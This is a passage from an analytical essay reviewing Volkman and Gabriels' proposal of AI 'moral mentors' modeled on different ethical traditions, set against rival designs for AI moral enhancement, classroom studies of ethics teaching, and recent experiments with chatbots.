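Volkman concludes the essay by arguing that a computer ethicist should be "a mentor and a gadfly" who helps people see for themselves what matters. The gadfly comes from Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates compares himself to an insect that keeps a sluggish horse awake. Volkman draws the idea of a mentor from Flick, who had described ETHICOMP as a "community mentor" for early-career researchers, and extends it to managers, policymakers and ordinary users. Eight years later, he and Gabriels proposed chatbots as mentors.

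Volkman hesitates to call this a theory of computer ethics and prefers to say that it describes a role. It leads him to disagree with Rogerson about science fiction, which Volkman welcomes if it gets people thinking. But if anything that starts an inquiry belongs to the field, it becomes difficult to say when work in the field has gone off topic, which was Rogerson's worry.

### The evidence from the classroom

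Volkman's evidence that discussion makes people more sensitive to ethical concerns is a study he wrote with Suzy Jagger of Roehampton University in London. *Helping students to see for themselves that ethics matters* (Jagger and Volkman, 2014) describes a student-led method for a compulsory first-year module in professional ethics. Students discussed the main concepts freely among themselves and were supposed to develop ethical knowledge within their own systems of values. Jagger and Volkman assessed the method through qualitative interviews with a selection of the undergraduates about their attitudes and behavior. The abstract gives no sample size or numerical results and mentions no control group.

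Such interviews can show how students experienced a course and may reveal effects that a questionnaire would miss, but they cannot establish how much the method changed anyone or whether lectures would have worked as well. Students may also tell an interviewer what they think she wants to hear.

*Rules and Values* (Jagger, 2016) describes the teaching in more detail. Students argued assigned sides in class debates and became passionate about winning for their team, and Jagger reports that both speakers and audience took the issues to heart. This differs somewhat from the open inquiry that Volkman describes, because students who defend an assigned position to win are working for an external reward, at least at first, though they may come to care about the question. Jagger also gives rules a larger role than Volkman does. She thinks a call center worker may need little beyond rules, while a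 manager will meet cases that no rule covers.

Her other studies were quantitative, and their results were mixed. *Moral judgment in computing undergraduates* (Jagger, 2011) used the Defining Issues Test, a standard American measure of moral reasoning, to test two groups of first-year students before and after the same lectures, debates and decision-making exercises. One group's scores rose significantly, while the other's fell, but not significantly. The samples were small, and Jagger doubts that the test suits students from different cultures. *Measuring Moral Judgment in Computing Undergraduates Using the Defining Issues Test* also reports two studies. The larger one, which had an experimental design, found no significant effect, and Jagger suggests that the students' younger average age may have been a factor. None of these studies tests Volkman's method directly, because the courses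 mixed debates with lectures and the test measures judgment, not whether students care.

Volkman softened his claim about inquiry before publication. In the preprint, he called it the "only way I know" to cultivate ethical sensitivity without encouraging mere compliance. In the journal, he called it the "best way I know" and described its effect as a hypothesis with some empirical support. But he also cut a remark that researchers disagree about how well inquiry works in science classrooms compared with more structured teaching. In both versions, he concedes that what inquiry teaches is notoriously hard to measure. Going by his argument against enforcement, this may be because the method is supposed to produce people who behave well when nobody is checking.

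## AI mentors: the work with Katleen Gabriels, 2021–2026

The kind of discussion Volkman recommended in 2015 needs a partner, and a good one can be hard to find outside a classroom. He and Katleen Gabriels later proposed that software could take on part of that role.

In 2021 Gabriels wrote a report for the Dutch bioethics association on using AI to form moral judgments, whose Dutch title means "Siri, what do you advise?". Volkman and Gabriels (2023) cite it in *AI Moral Enhancement* where they doubt that speed and consistency always improve a judgment and where they discuss what game-playing programs have learned, so those parts of the argument probably began with her.

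In July 2021, Gabriels and Volkman (2021) presented *On the Limits of Safe Moral Enhancement through AI Mentors* at the joint CEPE/IACAP conference on the philosophy and ethics of AI, held online instead of in Hamburg. The abstract, listed under Gabriels's name, says it may be impossible in principle for an AI system to do our moral thinking for us. By 2023 they were more willing to believe that a machine could learn to think morally, but argued that people would still be unwise to hand their moral thinking over to it.

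### Obeying a better machine

AI moral enhancement is the use of AI to make people morally better or better at moral judgment. Its supporters point out that people make decisions when they are tired or rushed, overlook facts and favor their own group. Volkman and Gabriels sort the proposals using a distinction from the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. In exhaustive enhancement, people improve by following the instructions of a morally superior machine, while in auxiliary enhancement, AI helps people make their own decisions.

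Eric Dietrich took the exhaustive approach to its extreme in 2001. He argued that machines would be so much more moral than humans that we ought to choose our own extinction and leave the planet to them. Volkman and Gabriels reply that we could not know the machines were better. Suppose a machine's answer were that hospitals should stop treating patients over eighty. People who have given up judging for themselves could not tell whether the answer was a moral insight they had missed or an error. A program that plays the board game Go can be judged by whether it wins. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with a move that experts first took for a mistake. Morality has no comparable test, so to call a machine's answers right we would already need to know the right answers, which we don't.

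They add that people barely understand their own moral standards. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told subjects about a brother and sister who sleep together once, by mutual consent and with contraception. Most condemned it immediately and then looked for a reason, and many kept their verdict even after repeatedly failing to find one. Should a morally competent AI approve, disapprove or be as stuck as they were? Consistency is also not always a virtue. Rosa Parks broke the law by keeping her seat on the bus and again by refusing to pay the fine, and a machine built to apply existing norms evenly would presumably have ruled against her both times.

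The argument about checking rules out blind obedience, but not learning from a machine that gives its reasons. A student can follow a proof she could never have found. The argument also only requires some people to keep their judgment, so a society could leave the checking to a small panel and let everyone else obey.

Volkman and Gabriels' second argument against that arrangement is about moral disengagement, which means ceasing to apply one's own moral judgment. They think moral judgment, like other skills, fades without practice. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) add a reason they take from the philosopher Iskra Fileva. Members of a community owe it to one another to do a share of its moral reasoning, so someone who always defers is free-riding on the rest.

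### Advisers and their values

Most people who write about AI moral enhancement reject Dietrich's conclusion and want AI to act as an adviser. Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed software that works from the user's own ranking of values and warns her when, for example, her physical state may be distorting her judgment. Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini later modeled an adviser on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is fully informed and impartial, but adapted the adviser to the user's own values.

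Michał Klincewicz objected that a user with bad values would only become more consistent in them. He wanted a program with moral content of its own. According to *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), a review of the field, his "moral reasoning engine" would openly present arguments from established theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism, and users who respond to reasons could then change their behavior.

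Volkman and Gabriels think auxiliary enhancement faces a dilemma. A landlord who ranks profit far above his tenants' comfort might ask whether he has to fix a broken heater in January. An adviser that works from his ranking can mention the fine he risks, or remind him that he once said he wanted to be fair, but it cannot question the ranking. An adviser with its own view of what tenants are owed can question the ranking, but if the landlord does not share that view, he can only do as he is told or carry on as before.

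The second half of the dilemma omits the possibility that the landlord might be persuaded. Klincewicz had such persuasion in mind, and Volkman and Gabriels hope for the same from their own mentors. They still disagree because Klincewicz's program would try to lead users to moral truths that somebody has already identified, and Volkman and Gabriels think nobody is in a position to list those truths.

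### A Socrates without opinions

Lara and Deckers proposed an assistant that makes no recommendations. It asks users to give their reasons and define their terms, points out contradictions, supplies facts and warns about biases. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) insists that it stay neutral between values because he thinks people do not become morally better when someone else pushes them toward a conclusion. He concludes that such an assistant, designed with some precautions, could do better than a human instructor using the same method.

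Volkman and Gabriels think this is nearly right. They object that the assistant has no point of view, whereas the real Socrates was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They quote Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading virtue ethicist, who held that a moral theory is inadequate if any clever adolescent can apply it, because sound practical conclusions depend on knowing what is truly worthwhile. The landlord could answer every question about his consistency without meeting anyone who thinks he is wasting his life.

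But Lara has a good reason to favor neutrality. A program that could argue endlessly for one fixed set of views would be well suited to indoctrination. Volkman and Gabriels' answer is to build many programs with conflicting views.

### Several mentors and one user

People have made moral progress so far by arguing with one another, in speech and through books and other media. Volkman and Gabriels call these people and their media a socio-technical system of moral engagement, and they want AI to improve the media without replacing the people. Each AI mentor would be a separate module with the outlook of one tradition. They suggest a virtual Epictetus, a virtual Confucius, more modern thinkers, and perhaps rival modules from the same tradition. The modules would debate with the user and each other. The transcript would grow into a book that the user co-writes and edits, and the whole system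 would resemble a library of such books. Developers could build the system one module at a time.

The term "mentor" describes what the modules do, but they are still tools. Volkman and Gabriels warn against confusing an AI mentor with a real one, and compare it to a "Facebook friend," who may not be a real friend.

Volkman and Gabriels count two earlier designs as modules. Klincewicz suggested robots that coach people in Stoic techniques, and Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin described companion robots that encourage attitudes in line with John Rawls's principles of justice. Lara's discussion suggests that the two designs do not fit equally well. The Stoic robot helps its owner stop brooding over things she cannot change, which leaves her freer to think. The Rawlsian robot steers her with incentives and mental shortcuts, and so partly bypasses her thinking. An AI mentor could adopt Rawls's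 principles from this design, but not its way of steering people.

The following example is invented and not from the paper. A woman's father has failed an eye test but still drives to the shops every morning. Should she report him to the licensing office?

A Stoic mentor based on Epictetus would probably begin by separating what is up to her, such as her honesty with her father, from what is not, such as his temper. Epictetus also thought that a daughter has duties to her father whatever kind of father he is. The mentor might ask whether she is hesitating for his sake or because she dreads a scene.

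A Confucian mentor would pay more attention to the relationship. In the *Analects*, Confucius advises children to correct their parents gently, and he does not admire a son who testified that his father had stolen a sheep. This mentor might ask whether she has talked to her father yet, and who would take him shopping if he stopped driving.

A utilitarian mentor based on John Stuart Mill would bring up the children who cross the road outside the shop. It would object that gentle correction could take months, during which other people bear the risk. The Confucian mentor could answer that if she reports him, he may stop listening to her and drive without a license.

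She might decide to start driving him herself tomorrow and to report him if he takes the car out again. None of the mentors proposed this, and they can't make her do it.

She could also have switched off the utilitarian mentor. People tend to think their own moral values are better than other people's, so many users would probably settle on a mentor who agrees with them. The debate between mentors gives some protection against this, but a user who is in charge can end it. Designers could require one dissenting voice at all times, though this would take away some of the user's control. Volkman and Gabriels could fairly reply that library readers are just as free to avoid books they would dislike.

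A developer also has to decide which commentaries make a module Confucian, and whether to build one for a tradition that denies women a say in their own marriages. Volkman and Gabriels mention tolerance and mutual respect as virtues that people have developed to keep moral debate peaceful, and these would justify leaving some modules out. But these virtues are themselves moral commitments that not every tradition accepts. The system therefore assumes more about morality than Volkman and Gabriels suggest when they say it presumes nothing about morality that we do not already know. According to *Meta-ethics and AI*, Klincewicz and Frank argue that any AI giving moral advice implicitly takes a position on whether moral facts exist independently of human attitudes. Different mentors could take different positions, but a believer who thinks God has settled the matter may not accept a design that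 presents his faith as one view among several.

More voices may also leave a user more confused. Volkman and Gabriels accept this, saying that a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder and that a conversation may end in *aporia*, the state of having no answer, as many of Socrates' did. That is reasonable for someone training her judgment over the years, but it is little help to a doctor who has to decide tonight, unless she did the training earlier. She may be tempted to have another program combine the advice. *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses AI advisers with different goals, raises the possibility that people will ask a moral adviser to help balance what the others tell them. With AI mentors, this would bring back the single adviser that the design was supposed to avoid.

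The effort may also be part of what makes moral improvement worth having. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, compare a woman who works on her character for years with one who gets the same character from a pill. They grant that the pill may cheapen the achievement, but argue that a Socratic AI does not, because it cannot improve anyone who does not do the thinking. The same argument would apply to AI mentors, which they do not discuss.

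### What would count as improvement

Volkman and Gabriels would measure success as a teacher does with a philosophy student, by the "clarity, cogency, profundity, and sensitivity" shown in the conversation. The woman with the half-blind father does well if she can explain her decision and knows the objections to it, whatever she decides. They say that whether AI mentors would bring this about is an empirical question. They also say that the conversation alone can improve people in some respects, and cite Jagger and Volkman's interviews with computing students, which are weak support for the claim.

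These measures don't require the right answers in advance, but a well-read swindler could score high on clarity and cogency, and perhaps on profundity. He might score low on sensitivity, if it means responding to other people's needs as well as noticing them. Landes and colleagues count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives. Berber (2025), in *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement*, argues that even methods aimed at character should eventually lead to better decisions and behavior. Volkman and Gabriels could agree, since practical wisdom includes acting well, but then a good transcript is only indirect evidence of success.

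Volkman and Gabriels admit that all this leaves people roughly where they were. An enthusiast for exhaustive enhancement would complain about that, but they see it as an advantage. They borrow Martha Nussbaum's distinction between external and internal transcendence. External transcendence means seeking to leave the human condition behind, as Odysseus would if he accepted Calypso's offer to make him a god, which Nussbaum discusses. He would get a different life with different aims, and it is unclear in what sense it would be better for *him*. Internal transcendence means becoming better by standards that people can reach from within a human life, as a parent does by learning to be more patient with her children.

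The distinction is a strong reply to those who promise that we would be better off as post-humans. It is a weaker reply to Dietrich, because he thinks the world would be better with machines in our place, which could be true even if it did us no good. The case against him has to rest mainly on the argument about checking.

### From GPT-3 to current chatbots

The technology in the paper is now dated. Volkman and Gabriels' main example was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that researchers had trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett often mistook its sentences for his. Volkman and Gabriels thought a similar model trained on Epictetus and his commentators could hold a conversation "that mostly works".

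Today's general-purpose chatbots can argue as a Stoic or a Confucian for as long as the user likes, with no special training, and many people already take moral questions to them. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, says people often do so quietly, and cites research in which people found AI more trustworthy than human ethics experts. These ratings measure people's impressions of the advice, not its quality. Still, Volkman and Gabriels's doubt that AI would soon judge better than a clever adolescent, which they called decisive against exhaustive enhancement, no longer looks decisive. Their argument about checking does not depend on that doubt, and it becomes more important as machines give advice that people find hard to fault.

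Another difficulty, which the paper does not consider, is that mentors built on the same AI model may share its moral leanings. Richter reports that recent versions of ChatGPT mostly give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas. Stoic and Confucian mentors built on such a model may differ mainly in vocabulary. Developers could test for this by giving all the mentors the same cases and checking whether their verdicts differ where the traditions do.

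### Responses and experiments

Philosophers have so far used Volkman and Gabriels's criticisms more than their remedy. Landes and colleagues cite them for the claim that exhaustive enhancement would erode moral skill, and the observation that both kinds of adviser encourage people to outsource their moral thinking. Landes and colleagues then endorse Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant and do not discuss the modules.

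However, Landes and colleagues' own distinction between deference and inspiration fits the modules fairly well. I defer to a friend if I take his word that it is raining, but he inspires me if he points at the window and I look for myself. Landes and colleagues want "inspiration machines", and they allow that a plain assertion can inspire if the listener treats it as something to think about, so a mentor with opinions could qualify. They add that users must find a machine credible enough to be worth their time but not so credible that they stop thinking. Naming a mentor after a famous figure such as Confucius would help convince users that it is worth their time, but some may find it harder to argue with.

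Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, agree with Volkman and Gabriels that a moral assistant has to justify its verdicts. In a footnote they rightly complain that Volkman and Gabriels say little in their paper about the patterns of reasoning such an assistant should follow. They propose that the assistant first work out what an abstract value such as loyalty requires in the case at hand, then check each possible action against that requirement. The first step draws on a particularist kind of virtue ethics, in which the relevant precepts vary with the situation. But the assistant would get its values from "the relevant moral authorities", which Volkman and Gabriels could hardly accept.

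Galatolo and colleagues also tested open models from four families, which were generally better at checking actions than at working out what a value requires. Three models scored above 95 percent at checking actions when they had to write out their reasoning, while the best score for working out what a value requires was about 80 percent. A smaller model did this grading, and it had matched human judges in only about three-quarters of test cases, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The researchers excluded closed models and those built for extended reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026.

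Berber lists the paper among the main proposals for AI moral enhancement and calls all of them speculative, because she knew of no tool built for the purpose. She concludes that no single approach does well on effectiveness, autonomy and the development of moral skill, and recommends developing a variety of tools. Volkman and Gabriels also want variety, but among the voices within one kind of tool.

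The closest thing to a test of their idea is an experiment reported in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025). In it, 217 university students discussed whether a self-driving car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. Some talked in groups of three, and others in pairs with a GPT-5 agent that posed as a third person and was either supportive or contrarian. With the supportive agent, more of the students' claims came with both reasons and qualifications than in the all-human groups. The contrarian agent modestly widened the range of moral concerns that came up. Both agents kept the discussion closer to the topic. The students' final decisions depended mainly on their initial views.

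This result is mildly encouraging by Volkman and Gabriels' measures, since they care more about the quality of the conversation than the verdict. It is less encouraging for the idea that people reason better when someone opposes them, because the gain in argument quality came from the agreeable partner. Richter argues that people need resistance to develop judgment, and that chatbots which mainly affirm their users' ideas remove that resistance. The finding and Richter's argument could both be right if support helps people state a view well and opposition helps them notice what it leaves out. The experiment cannot show whether using a chatbot strengthens or weakens judgment over time. The task was brief, the students did not know they were talking to a machine, and Jin and colleagues make no claim about long-term moral development.

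*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares personas for a moral assistant in a study with a sample of 360. A "Virtue Exemplar" scored highest for overall suitability. The paper recommends it as the default in a system that switches personas to suit the situation and the user's emotional state. This would be more convenient than a library of mentors, but the software would choose whom the user hears from, whereas Volkman and Gabriels leave that choice to the user.

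Some people already use chatbots much as the paper imagined. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users describe working through moral dilemmas with AI, and Buddhists describe reflecting on their practice with it. One Buddhist without access to a teacher preferred AI to nothing. Others thought machines should have no part in shaping moral or religious beliefs. Because these are users' own accounts, they are better evidence of demand for AI mentors than of any effect on people's judgment.
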